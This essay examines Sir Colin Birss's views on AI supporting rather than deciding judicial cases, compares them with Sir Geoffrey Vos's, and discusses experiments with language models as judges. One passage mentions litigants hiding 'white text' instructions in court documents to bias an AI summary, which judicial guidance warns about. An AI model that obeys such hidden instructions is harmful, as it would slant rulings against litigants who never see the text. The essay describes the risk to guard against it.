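# Colin Birss on whether AI could or should make judicial decisions

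## Who Colin Birss is, and how he separates helping a judge from deciding a case

Sir Colin Birss is Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales, and the judiciary's lead judge for artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2026 he issued a statement that allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. A judicial decision here is a ruling by a court or tribunal that settles the parties' rights or obligations. Assistance is work done for a judge, such as a summary or a consistency check, that leaves the ruling to the judge. Birss has explained the difference mostly through examples from his own work. He also suggested in 2024 that AI might one day decide some cases better than people.

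Birss specialises in patent law, and King (2026), in *Colin Birss takes on further administrative duties*, called him one of the UK's most prominent patent judges. According to the judiciary's announcement, *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls*, he joined the Bar in 1990, became a High Court judge in 2013 and joined the Court of Appeal in 2021, when he also became Deputy Head of Civil Justice. He took on the AI role in 2023. In November 2025 he became Chancellor of the High Court, with day-to-day charge of the business and property courts, and in November 2026 he succeeded Sir Geoffrey Vos as Master of the Rolls. The Master of the Rolls ranks second only to the Lady Chief Justice, oversees the judges of around 140 county courts and chairs the committee that writes the rules of civil procedure. Sources disagree about whether Birss gave up the AI role when he became Chancellor. Rozenberg,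 in *Judging AI*, wrote in April 2026 that he had, but a November 2026 notice in Scottish Legal News, *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI and legal reasoning*, gives him both the AI title and that of Master of the Rolls, and reports from October also give him the AI role.

The AI in question is nearly always a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that can read, summarise and write language. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both run on such models. The model produces text by predicting the next word or part of a word, and the most likely wording is sometimes false. Presenting false material as fact, such as citing a case that does not exist, is called a hallucination. In *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), a speech to the City of London Law Society, Birss said these systems differ in two ways from the computers lawyers were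 used to. They at least appear to operate as if they understood English, and they do not answer the same question in the same way every time. The first difference is why a judge might want to use one, and the second is a reason to check its output.

### What the machine does and what stays with the judge

Birss gave his earliest and best-known example in September 2023, when he told a Law Society conference that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment he was writing, and had put the resulting paragraph in the judgment. The law firm Ashfords reported his words the same day, in *Lord Justice of Appeal uses ChatGPT and put it in his judgment* (2023). ChatGPT drafted the paragraph, but Birss already knew the law, was about to write much the same thing himself, and could tell whether the answer was acceptable.

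The judge in that example could check the answer only because he already knew the field. Had he asked about a field he did not know, an invented case could have ended up in the judgment. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's current guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), makes the same distinction. It does not recommend AI for legal research, though it accepts that a judge may find the tools useful as a reminder of material he or she would recognise as correct. It also accepts using AI to summarise, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate.

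By 2026 Birss had moved from using AI for drafting to using it for checking. When he finishes writing a judgment, he gives it to the secure version of Copilot on his computer and asks it to find any internal inconsistencies. In the Law Society speech he called the results "remarkably effective", and said that he does not always agree with the suggestions but has clarified the wording of draft judgments because of them. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he told trade mark lawyers in May, "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me." He added that a clerk or judicial assistant could do a similar job, but that the software takes seconds.

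Here the order of events protects the judge's role, because the judge has decided the result and written the reasons before the AI system receives them. An inconsistency might go deeper than wording. If a finding of fact contradicts the conclusion, the judge has to think again, and although a machine will have prompted the rethinking, the judge still does it. Not every judge is as impressed with the tool as Birss is. A part-time judge who wrote to Rozenberg found the secure Copilot "not very adept" at locating sources of law, and preferred to use language models for feedback on the tone, bias and readability of judgments already published.

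Anonymised judgments follow the same sequence. The judge writes the judgment in the ordinary way, the AI suggests details to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. This comes up most in family cases, where courts want to publish their reasoning without identifying the people involved. Some judges told Birss that, besides names, the system had flagged combinations of harmless-looking facts that could together reveal who someone was, a risk known as jigsaw identification. A missed detail could do real harm to a family's privacy, but it would not change the outcome of the case.

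The remaining example is a proposal, and it makes the distinction harder to draw. In a lecture at King's College London, *Future Visions of Justice* (2024), Birss said he would like every judge who receives a new case to get a cover sheet briefly summarising it. In the Court of Appeal, judicial assistants, who are young lawyers spending a year there, already summarise every case. In a second speech that year, *The Impact and Value of AI for IP and the Courts* (2024), Birss pointed out that the system could not afford such help for the district judges, circuit judges and part-time judges who make up most of the judiciary. A language model might give them a one-page summary of most sets of papers.

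Birss compared a good summary to lossy compression, the term in information theory for compressing data past the point where some information must be discarded. Mobile phones do this when they drop the higher frequencies of speech, and the listener can still follow the conversation. He thought the most useful legal summaries also leave things out, and that pedants write bad ones because they cannot bear to omit anything. He therefore accepted from the start that the cover sheet would be incomplete and might contain mistakes. "Perfect accuracy is not required," he said, because the sheet was meant to speed up the judge's preparation.

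A tax judge has since used AI summaries in preparing a ruling, the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). In eleven appeals over offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake, the taxpayers wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to disclose five categories of documents. Judge Christopher McNall ordered further searches and disclosure in four categories, with limits on two of these, and refused the fifth. He added a section explaining that he had used AI principally to summarise the documents and had done no legal research with it. He had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He described the weighing of the arguments and the framing of the order as "entirely mine". Irish Legal News, in *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*, thought the ruling was the first published UK decision of its kind.

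McNall also said he chose this case because it concerned a discrete point of case management, both sides had set out their positions fully in writing, and he did not have to assess any witness's honesty. Those limits are sensible, but they make *VP Evans* weak evidence about AI summaries in a trial where the facts are disputed and the judge must decide whom to believe.

### Personal responsibility and the position statement

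In all of these examples, the judge remains responsible for the result. Birss reduced the judicial guidance to three points in his speech of April 2026. Each judge may choose whether to use AI. Judges must use only systems they are sure are secure, and they now have two, Copilot and one that the courts service and the Ministry of Justice developed in house. The content of a judgment is the judge's "full and sole responsibility", whatever helped to produce it. Birss told the trade mark lawyers that the idea of a judge citing a non-existent case and then blaming the AI was "obviously ridiculous".

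The rule gives a judge strong reason to check. It also spares the losing party from arguing about whether the judge, the software or the company that made it was at fault. But it cannot reveal how far a machine influenced the ruling. A judge can in good faith take responsibility for a view of the case that came from a summary. McNall cited a test from an earlier tax case, *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, under which it must be clear from a fair reading of the decision that the judge brought independent judgment to the issues. That test applies to the written reasons. If the summary omitted a point and the judge never considered it, those reasons may not show the omission. The parties may not even know there was a summary, because the guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work, though McNall volunteered the information.

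The position statement of 9 October 2026 turns this practice into policy. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* commits the judiciary to a "cautious but positive" approach, in which AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The fullest press account is Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. AI may not determine the outcome of a case. Nor may it displace the judge's reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, meaning the choices that the law leaves to the judge. The second prohibition reaches further than the first. A judge who privately settled on a winner and then had a language model work out the reasons would have decided the outcome personally, and would still be in breach. (Birss said in May that he knew of no judge who had AI write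 whole judgments.)

Every AI output used in judicial work must be "reviewed, verified and approved by ..." (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK, protect it to the standard that large organisations expect, and have no access to the web. Pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work. They also tested how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports error rates.

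A steering group will examine the legal, ethical, operational and security questions before any new product or use goes ahead. Birss chairs it as lead judge for AI, so he will have a large say in which uses count as helping a judge and which count as deciding a case. He will have plenty of borderline proposals to consider. The courts service publicly takes the same position as the judges, and promises in its plan for AI adoption (HMCTS, 2026) that the technology will not replace judicial decisions. Yet the Ministry of Justice has announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges. The trial is to include legal research, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, although the guidance advises judges not to use AI for that task.

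### The summary that the judge reads first

Birss already knew the law when he pasted in the ChatGPT paragraph, and the ruling is already written when Copilot reads his judgments or suggests redactions. By contrast, a judge reads a case summary before forming any view of the case. Suppose a builder sues for an unpaid bill and the customer's defence, buried in a long and muddled statement, is that the work was dangerous. A one-page AI summary describes the case as a dispute about late payment. The judge then opens the file looking for dates and invoices, and reads the complaints about the work as an excuse. The AI hasn't decided anything, but it has arguably begun to assess the evidence.

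Birss gave slightly different replies in his two speeches of 2024. At King's College he said that once the judge has heard the parties, the summary is no longer relevant and any inaccuracies in it do not matter. In December he added that the judge would still read into the case in the normal way, only more efficiently. He also compared the AI summary with the ones judges already receive. If a summary by a lawyer one year into the job does not decide an appeal, it is hard to see why an AI summary should decide a county court claim.

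This reply has considerable merit, because each side at a hearing has a strong interest in correcting any false impression the judge has arrived with. In the example above, the customer would presumably spend most of the hearing doing so. But the reply depends on judges being able to put a first impression aside once they hear better information, and psychologists have found that people, including judges, are not very good at this. An initial figure or suggestion pulls later judgments towards it, even when it deserves no weight, an effect called anchoring.

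Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested this on 167 US federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). The judges read about the same serious injury and said how much they would award. Some first had to rule on a plainly meritless motion to dismiss the claim for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, nearly 30 per cent less than the $1,249,000 awarded by judges who never saw the motion. The experiment shows that professional training is not enough to make a judge immune to this kind of influence. But it is old, it involved a number rather than a narrative, and no advocate argued the other side, so it cannot show that a slanted summary would still influence a judge after a contested hearing.

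Research in a working court suggests a milder risk from algorithmic advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on release before trial saw a computed risk score in some cases and not in others. Providing the score made little overall difference to the decisions, so judges do not simply do what a machine recommends. But a summary is harder to ignore than a risk score, because the judge first learns what the file contains from the summary, whereas a score is a separate opinion that the judge can compare with the file and disregard. Birss's proposal still needs to be tested with summaries written by a language model, which neither experiment used.

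Some cases also have no hearing. *VP Evans* was decided on the papers by agreement, so nobody had the chance to correct McNall's first impression in person. He instead checked the summaries himself. Similarly, under the guidance all judges "must always read the underlying documents". Unlike a hearing, this safeguard also covers cases decided on the papers, but its value depends heavily on how the judge reads. Comparing a summary with its sources line by line will expose a false statement. An omission is harder to catch, because there is no line to check, and lossy compression works by omission. Birss himself mentioned in 2024 that judges are trained to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for material that supports what one already thinks. A judge who reads the summary before the documents is exposed to that bias. The guidance leaves the order of reading to the judge. Reading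 the main documents first would use up some of the time saved, but it would make the summary a check on the judge's own understanding.

The comparison with judicial assistants also has limits. Different assistants make different mistakes, whereas one approved tool that summarised most of the country's civil claims could repeat the same slant in thousands of them. A litigant could also bias a summary by hiding instructions in a document so that a computer reads them and a person does not, a technique called "white text" that the guidance warns judges about.

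Birss's most promising answer to these problems, which he mentioned only in passing at King's College, is that the court could also give the summary to the parties. The customer in the building dispute would then see at once that the defence was missing from it, and could say so before the judge had gone far wrong. This would also deal with the secrecy problem, at least for summaries.

Birss's own position seems to have become stricter since March 2024, when he thought that errors in a summary would not matter once the judge had heard the parties. The statement he issued in October 2026 requires judges to verify every output used in judicial work, and it is hard to read that as excluding a summary that tells the judge what the case is about. A summary the judge has to check against the file saves less time than one the judge can skim and forget. Whether it still saves enough time to be useful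 to a district judge with a full list and no assistant depends on how much checking the pilots found necessary.

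## Birss's answer to "could" and to "should"

Birss discussed machines as decision-makers in both of his 2024 speeches, and he distinguished whether AI could decide cases from whether it should. The first question depends on the technology, which he expected to improve, but the second is a question of ethics and human rights that better technology will not settle.

### How well AI can decide a case

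At King's College, Birss talked about Annie Jump Cannon and Williamina Fleming, who helped classify the stars at Harvard around 1900. People called their group the Harvard computers, because a computer was then a person who did calculations. Birss concluded that it is usually a mistake to argue that machines will never manage a particular information-processing task. He said anyone who wants to keep human judges needs to argue instead that a system of justice must have people at its heart.

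Birss still expected the word "judge" to go on meaning a person. Machines took over the calculating that Cannon and Fleming did, but both women were also scientists, and scientists are still people. The comparison supports his expectation only if deciding cases is more like their science than their calculating, and the history of a word cannot show that.

In December, Birss suggested that an AI system might become a better decision-maker than a judge in cases with a great deal of data, by taking in far more of it than a person can. He did not believe AI was "anywhere near that yet", but he would "not like to bet against" it getting there in the not-too-distant future.

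Two experiments published since then give a better idea of what the technology can do. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave language models cases that US federal judges had decided in earlier studies. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Some versions included a precedent that supported the conviction, and others included one that undermined it. The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, which should have made no difference to the legal question.

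The 31 judges in the original study tended to favour the remorseful defendant and gave the precedent little weight, while GPT-4o did the opposite. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40 per cent of the judges. Birss had imagined a machine with a superior grasp of large files, but the trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for GPT-4o to read alongside everything else, so it worked from its own summary.

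In the second, more ordinary case, a woman is severely injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and a court has already valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann, who designed the original study, took to be the state where both people lived.

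By that standard, the 61 judges in the original study followed the law 52 per cent of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Among older models, GPT-4o followed the law in 90 per cent of its decisions, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each did so in 50 per cent.

The figure of 52 per cent is unfair to the judges, because South Dakota's test is flexible and Posner and Saran are not sure that a judge who chose the place of the accident was wrong. Their results for the separate versions of the case imply that judges followed the clear Wyoming rule about 77 per cent of the time and the South Dakota test about 45 per cent. Even 77 per cent is a rough estimate, because each version had fewer than eight judges on average, and they had 50 minutes each and no clerks.

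Some of the judges may also have departed from the law on purpose. Only 31 per cent of them applied the damages cap, although the law called for it in 46 per cent of their cases. They may have thought it unjust to take two-thirds of her damages from a badly injured woman. If judges ought to soften the law in this way, GPT-5's perfect score counts against it. Birss spoke of a "better decision maker" without saying what would make one better, and these experiments show that the answer matters. Posner himself said in an April lecture that language models were unlikely to replace human judges anytime soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

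Neither experiment tested how well models decide disputed facts, which is a large part of a trial judge's work. The war crimes appeal came with a statement of agreed facts, and in the car accident case an earlier judge had already made the findings, so no model had to choose between two accounts of what happened. The results are good evidence that leading models can apply a legal rule to settled facts at least as reliably as judges working under time pressure, and Birss's "anywhere near" is already out of date for such questions. But we can learn very little from the experiments about how well a model would resolve a dispute between a builder and a customer over what they agreed in the customer's kitchen.

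### Which decisions people might keep

Birss said that if a machine could decide cases well, society would have to choose which decisions to give it. He said one could imagine wanting humans to keep deciding cases about children and whether someone had committed a crime. One might also imagine AI dealing more efficiently with many small money claims, such as those for unpaid debts. The AI would make the first decision, with a possible right of appeal to a human judge. He did not propose that any court try this.

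Birss did not explain why he sorted the cases this way, but some reasons are easy to suggest. A court can usually reverse a mistaken order to pay £800, but no payment can give back years in prison or a childhood spent away from a parent. Small claims are also numerous, so a modest saving on each would add up. Birss also did not specify which human rights he meant. The obvious candidate is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal.

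Birss's sorting would give the smallest claims to machines, but the size of a claim is a poor guide to how hard it is to decide or how much it matters. A dispute over £2,000 can depend entirely on which of two people is telling the truth, and the result may hurt the loser more than losing £2 million would hurt a bank. Judiciary NI's *BICBA Annual Law Forum Opening Address* (2025), which refers to Birss's December speech, warns against treating civil and commercial cases as less in need of human agency. It also warns of "two-tier justice", in which machines judge some cases and people judge the rest.

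One answer is that a quick decision by a machine may be better than a long wait for a judge, or than giving up. Birss has made a similar argument about legal advice. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that he told a conference of legal regulators that a real lawyer is far better than a chatbot, but that many people using chatbots would never see a real lawyer, so the chatbot improves on what they had before. The argument is weaker for rulings, because a litigant can ignore bad advice or get a second opinion, whereas a ruling binds the losing side, which may never have wanted a faster process.

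An example from Birss's December speech makes this concern more pressing. He described Garfield, in effect an AI law firm with one solicitor in overall charge, which helps people bring debt claims in the county court. It drafts and files the claim, and obtains default judgment if nobody defends it. Birss welcomed it as a way of opening up the courts. But if an AI system also decided defended claims, a case could go from first letter to final order with little attention from anyone but the alleged debtor.

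### The instalment formula

The courts already let a computer make one kind of order. In the online system for civil money claims (governed by Practice Direction 51R when Birss described it in March 2024), a defendant can admit a debt and ask for time to pay. The defendant fills in a form about income and outgoings, the computer uses a formula to calculate an affordable instalment, and the court orders that amount. Anyone unhappy with the order can ask a judge to reconsider it, and the judge can decide differently.

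Before the online system, a member of the court staff did the same sum from a formula on a sheet of paper. When the rule-makers set out to automate the process, they found that different parts of the court system had accidentally been using two slightly different formulas. They chose one and annexed it to the rule. Birss pointed out the irony that turning the formula into code had made the system more transparent, because the public could now read the formula. As far as he knew, the change had caused no difficulty and attracted very little comment.

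Suppose, for illustration, that a formula of this type subtracts a defendant's essential costs from her weekly income and orders her to pay half of what is left. She earns £400 a week and spends £340 on rent, food and other essentials, which leaves £60. She therefore pays £30 a week and clears a debt of £1,200 in 40 weeks. If the court has mistakenly recorded her rent as £20 a week too low, she is ordered to pay £40 a week instead, and she can point to the exact figure that is wrong. If her boiler has just broken and the form has no box for that, she can go to the judge.

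Birss acknowledged that this algorithm is much simpler than a language model, but complexity is only part of the difference. The defendant has already admitted that she owes the money, so the computer does not decide who wins. It did not take over any discretion either, because the staff member who used to do the sum had none. The human rule-makers made the one real choice when they picked the formula.

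A language model deciding whether the customer owes the builder anything would have to read two inconsistent accounts, a few photographs and some text messages, and settle on one version of events. No rule could list in advance how much weight each of those deserves, so the court would have nothing comparable to publish, and the losing party could not point to a mistaken figure. The model might also reach a different result if given the same papers again. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked an earlier generation of models to pick the winner in hypothetical legal disputes and found that some gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions. GPT-5's 200 correct answers suggest that newer models are much steadier, at least when the law points clearly one way.

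So the formula is a good precedent for the safeguard, because people accept an automatic order when the calculation is public and anyone who objects can go to a judge. But it does not show that they would accept a machine's decision about who was lying.

### Bias, reasons and a second AI

In December, Birss briefly addressed two common objections to AI decisions. One was bias in the model, which he said might be manageable with appropriate training data and monitoring. He had said in March that people are biased too, and that a machine searching documents might not share their confirmation bias.

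The experiments partly support him. Posner and Saran tested eight models on the car accident case, and none favoured the more sympathetic party. In the war crimes appeal, sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o. When they told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, it still treated the defendant's remorse as irrelevant.

But a model can have a bias that no judge would have. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent by being right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the local rule was. A court system that relied on it would have repeated that mistake in every Wyoming case.

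Monitoring would have caught this one, since anybody who compared the two states would have seen the pattern. That was possible because the designers of the experiment had fixed the right answers in advance, which nobody can do for real disputes. If an AI system found for landlords more often than for tenants, a monitor would have to work out whether the system was biased or the landlords had better cases, and would probably need human judges to decide a sample of the same claims. A court that buys its AI from a large technology company would also find it difficult to ensure that the training data is appropriate, because the company chooses the data.

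The other objection was that nobody can tell why an AI system reached its decision. Birss replied that, from what he had read, it may become possible to explain such decisions in future. Judges' written reasons set out a legal justification, but they too may leave out what actually influenced the decision. In the war crimes study, the defendant's attitude appears to have influenced the judges, yet none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result, whereas Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's 100 decisions. Requiring an AI system to give a complete account of what caused its decision would therefore ask for more than litigants get now.

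Birss then took the idea further in a thought experiment with two AI systems. One analyses the material and decides the case. The other receives the decision and writes a judgment giving reasons for it. He asked whether we would tolerate that if the reasoning was cogent, but left the question open.

A good reason to answer no is that the second system would begin with the result and, if it was good at its job, could write an equally cogent judgment for the other side. Its judgment would then be no evidence that the right side had won. The car accident case shows how easily this could happen. In a South Dakota version where the accident took place in Kansas, one judge wrote that the shared home in Nebraska "seems trivial" beside so many links with Kansas, and applied Kansas law. On almost the same facts, GPT-5 treated the shared home as decisive and applied Nebraska law. Both arguments are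 respectable, and a capable writing system could produce either on request. Posner and Saran think South Dakota law may permit either.

Human judges can also decide first and find reasons afterwards. But a judge who cannot justify a result has a chance to change it, and that chance disappears when one system decides and another only writes the reasons. A designer could restore some of it by letting the second system send a case back when it found no respectable argument for the decision. That would catch absurd rulings but miss mistaken ones that were arguable. It would also leave a problem for the appeal that Birss wanted as a safeguard, because the losing party would be attacking reasons that had played no part in the decision, and could refute them all without addressing whatever had led the first system to its answer.

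### People at the heart of the system

In his December speech, Birss could imagine AI deciding a large number of small money claims. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with what he had said nine months earlier, in March, when he could not imagine a legal system without people "at its heart as key representatives and decision makers".

The two are compatible if "at its heart" does not mean "in every case". The March lecture supports that reading, because in it Birss defended the instalment formula, under which a computer produces the order and a judge is available to anyone who objects. His small-claims idea has the same structure, but the computer would decide whether a person owes the money at all, rather than only the size of an instalment.

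Much then depends on the kind of appeal available. A defendant who dislikes an instalment order can have a judge reconsider it with complete freedom. An ordinary civil appeal in England and Wales is much narrower, because the losing party usually needs permission and the appeal court normally reviews the earlier decision instead of rehearing the case. If AI decided small claims and only an ordinary appeal were available, many people would never have a human judge consider their evidence. A simple right to a fresh decision by a judge would fit Birss's March principle far better, but it would save judges' time only if most losing parties did not use it.

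Some of them may not appeal against a wrong order to pay £600 because they read English poorly, work nights or are frightened of courts, and a low appeal rate would then look like satisfaction. Birss told the legal regulators in 2026 that "You can indeed use AI even though you don't trust it", provided you remember that you are not trusting it. That is sensible advice for a judge checking a summary. But in his small-claims example nobody would check the decision until somebody appealed, so the losing party would have to question it, and they may be the person least able to do so.

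The position statement of October 2026 rules out, for now, the small-claims idea and both halves of the two-AI experiment. Birss may not have changed his mind, since in December 2024 he was speculating about a future capability, whereas the statement covers what judges may do with the tools they have. He was due to return to the subject in a lecture at the University of Glasgow on 20 November 2026, which Scottish Legal News announced as *AI and Legal Reasoning*, but no text or report of it seems to have appeared by early December.

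Birss made his most recent published remark on AI deciding cases about a week before the statement. He told the regulators that if AI ever made decisions in place of judges, "it would require some proper legislative basis to do it", as Rose reported. In 2024 he had said that "we" would need to decide which decisions to give to AI, without saying who "we" were. The later remark points to Parliament, and it means that the judges could not introduce AI decisions simply by rewriting their own policy. Legislation would also have to say what kind of appeal the losing party gets, which would determine how many of these cases a human judge would see.

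## How Birss's view compares with that of Sir Geoffrey Vos

Sir Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor as Master of the Rolls, has said much more than Birss about which cases machines might decide and which laws stand in the way. He raised the subject in at least eight speeches between March 2024 and August 2026, and he changed his mind on some important points.

Vos (2024), in *AI*, a speech to the Manchester Law Society, said parties might soon ask why a machine could not make routine decisions more quickly, subject to an appeal to a human judge, but he did not pursue the question. That November he gave a much fuller account in the Blackstone lecture at Oxford, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024), where he arranged decisions along a spectrum. He put broadly mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension or of damages for an injury, at one end. He put more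 complex legal questions, on which an AI might soon write a judgment in minutes, in the middle. Decisions that depend on empathy, such as whether to take a child from its parents or switch off a life support machine, were at the far end. He thought people's confidence in the technology, the extra cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental rights should determine how far along the spectrum AI could go.

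### Damages in minutes

Vos's usual example is one of the more mechanical decisions, the assessment of personal injury damages. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he told the Legal Geek conference that nobody could really tell him why AI should not do this from the authorities in the textbooks. An AI would need a couple of minutes, he said, whereas the wait for a judge might be more like two years. He had said earlier, in his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) at Durham University, that the judge's figure might be identical.

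Pain has no market price, so a court values an injury by comparing it with earlier awards. Suppose past awards for a certain shoulder injury run from £10,000 to £16,000. A claimant who recovered within a year should get an award near the bottom, while one who can no longer lift her child should get one near the top. The court then adds lost earnings and the cost of care, and calculating these is largely arithmetic. A language model with access to every recent award could plausibly do all of this well.

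But the exercise is mechanical only once the facts are settled. If the insurer has a video of the claimant carrying a sofa, the court must first decide whether she has exaggerated her injury. Vos's example works best where the insurer admits fault and both sides accept the medical evidence and disagree only about the amount.

### "Inevitable"

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture in Edinburgh on 30 April 2026, Vos said it was "now inevitable" that basic economics would lead machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He said dedicated programs would decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do. Courts would at first use them only when the parties agreed, but agreement would "rapidly become automatic" once people saw how much faster and cheaper the programs were. He guessed that the practice would spread further than many people now imagine.

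This forecast is less dramatic than it sounds, because a machine that only suggests an answer to a judge also "informs" the decision. Vos had made almost the same forecast two weeks earlier in Exeter, in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026), where he was describing justice in 15 or 20 years' time. He went further in Sydney that August, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), calling it inevitable that AI would itself be the judge "in some fields in some places". But he thought that in common law countries even AI advice to judges on who should win was probably "some way ahead", and he noted that most countries had neither built nor tested the models they would need.

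His evidence that people will accept machine decisions comes mainly from outside the courts. eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them reportedly with no human involved. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that are argued only on paper. It evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews. These examples show that people will use a cheap, quick process they have signed up to. They are weaker evidence that people would accept a machine's decisions from a court, which can compel a defendant to take part and have her property seized if she does not pay.

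Vos also applied his argument from cost to judges, this time as a warning. An AI might write a judgment in minutes that a judge would need days or weeks to check. If checking takes as long as deciding, the AI saves no time, so a court short of money will press its judges to check less. In the Blackstone lecture, Vos credited Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, with seeing how easily this defeats a rule that humans must decide, since the official simply signs a list of decisions that a machine has prepared.

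In Sydney, Vos imagined a judge with 1,000 such decisions to approve. At 15 minutes each, they would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. At two minutes each, the judge could finish within a week and would still formally have decided every case.

The strength of this pressure depends on the work. A judge can check a calculation of lost earnings much faster than she could produce it, so the AI saves time even if she checks everything. To check a finding that one witness was more believable than another, she has to go back to all the evidence. The pressure to approve without checking will therefore be greatest in the cases where a machine's mistake is hardest to see. A court could examine a random sample thoroughly to find out how often the system goes wrong, but that would not help a person whose case was wrongly decided and fell outside the sample.

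Even so, "inevitable" is too strong. Governments will want machine decisions because they cost less, but Vos himself says courts cannot impose them without new legislation, and Parliament could refuse to pass it or could pay for more judges.

### Reasons for caution

Vos gives as much attention to the case against machine decisions. He argues that judicial decisions differ from others because they are the last resort. If a government uses AI to work out someone's pension, that person can challenge the result in court. If the court is still wrong after an appeal, there is usually nowhere else to go. Vos told Legal Geek that Parliament is unlikely to change the law to correct one ordinary award of damages.

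At Durham, Vos saw the difficulty with this argument. If the losing party can appeal to a human judge, the machine's ruling is not final, and many people will ask why a machine should not make the first decision. The argument therefore supports having human judges hear appeals much better than it supports having them sit at first instance, when a court first decides a case.

Vos also argues that machines cannot feel empathy or show mercy, and that people value these qualities in a judge. His objection is not about accuracy, because in the Blackstone lecture he expected AI to match or beat humans even at tasks that involve some empathy. At Durham he withdrew what he called his "perhaps too unequivocal" statement that people would never accept machines making the most human decisions. He now accepted that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a child custody dispute.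 This was a smaller change than he implied, because in the published text of the Blackstone lecture he had said only that most people would "probably" find such decisions inconceivable now.

It is also difficult to base a legal line on empathy, because almost any case can matter a great deal to the person in it. Vos pointed out in the Blackstone lecture that a pedestrian may be distressed when a machine gives her less than she expected, even though the calculation was mechanical.

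His third concern is that the law may stop developing. A model reflects what people knew and thought when its makers trained it, and many legal questions have more than one right answer (Vos, like Birss, has noticed that machines can argue either side). If an AI set every injury award by looking at earlier ones, it would eventually be relying mostly on its own awards. If people then came to think that courts had long undervalued psychological injuries, human judges could raise the level on appeal, but only if enough claimants appealed and the judges still knew the field well enough to see the problem. Vos fears that people may eventually be unable to check what the machine decides.

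### Article 6 and the other legal limits

Vos has changed his view of Article 6, the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, more than any other part of his argument. In the Blackstone lecture he doubted that it would help, because AI decisions might one day be demonstrably fair and impartial, and because a judge who took advice from an AI could still be independent. Six months later at Durham, he thought an AI was probably not an independent and impartial tribunal, though he could see both sides. By August 2026 he thought an AI could "probably never" be one, but acknowledged that others disagreed.

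He argued at Durham that a machine can only mimic independence because its answers depend on its programming and training. He conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges too, so he relied mainly on the machine's lack of empathy. That is a weak reading of Article 6, which requires independence and impartiality and does not mention empathy. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant made the judges less impartial.

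In Sydney, Vos added that the right to a human judicial decision is deeply entrenched in the constitution and that changing it would "incontrovertibly" take legislation. This argument is more persuasive, and a court could accept it without deciding whether a machine can be impartial. The Article 6 question would still matter to Parliament, however. If an AI can never be a proper tribunal, a statute that forced people to accept its decisions, without a full hearing before a judge afterwards, would probably breach the Convention.

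In Edinburgh, Vos also said that article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation "seemingly" prevents wholly automated decisions that affect a person's legal rights. He described article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring effective human oversight of AI in justice systems, which the Act treats as high-risk. He does not think either law is enough, because both would allow a human to approve a machine's recommendation. In Edinburgh, he said he expected pressure to amend them.

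In the Blackstone lecture, Vos had therefore suggested a new fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy. The word "material" is presumably meant to exclude a judge who just signs the list. But somebody would still have to decide how much consideration is enough, and Vos admitted that it would be hard to identify the decisions the right should cover.

### What Vos would require first

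In Edinburgh, Vos said that people should give up a human decision only with their fully informed consent, and only after Parliament had changed the law following a "mature and careful debate". In Sydney, he said that resisting machine decisions made without such consent was an essential element of the rule of law.

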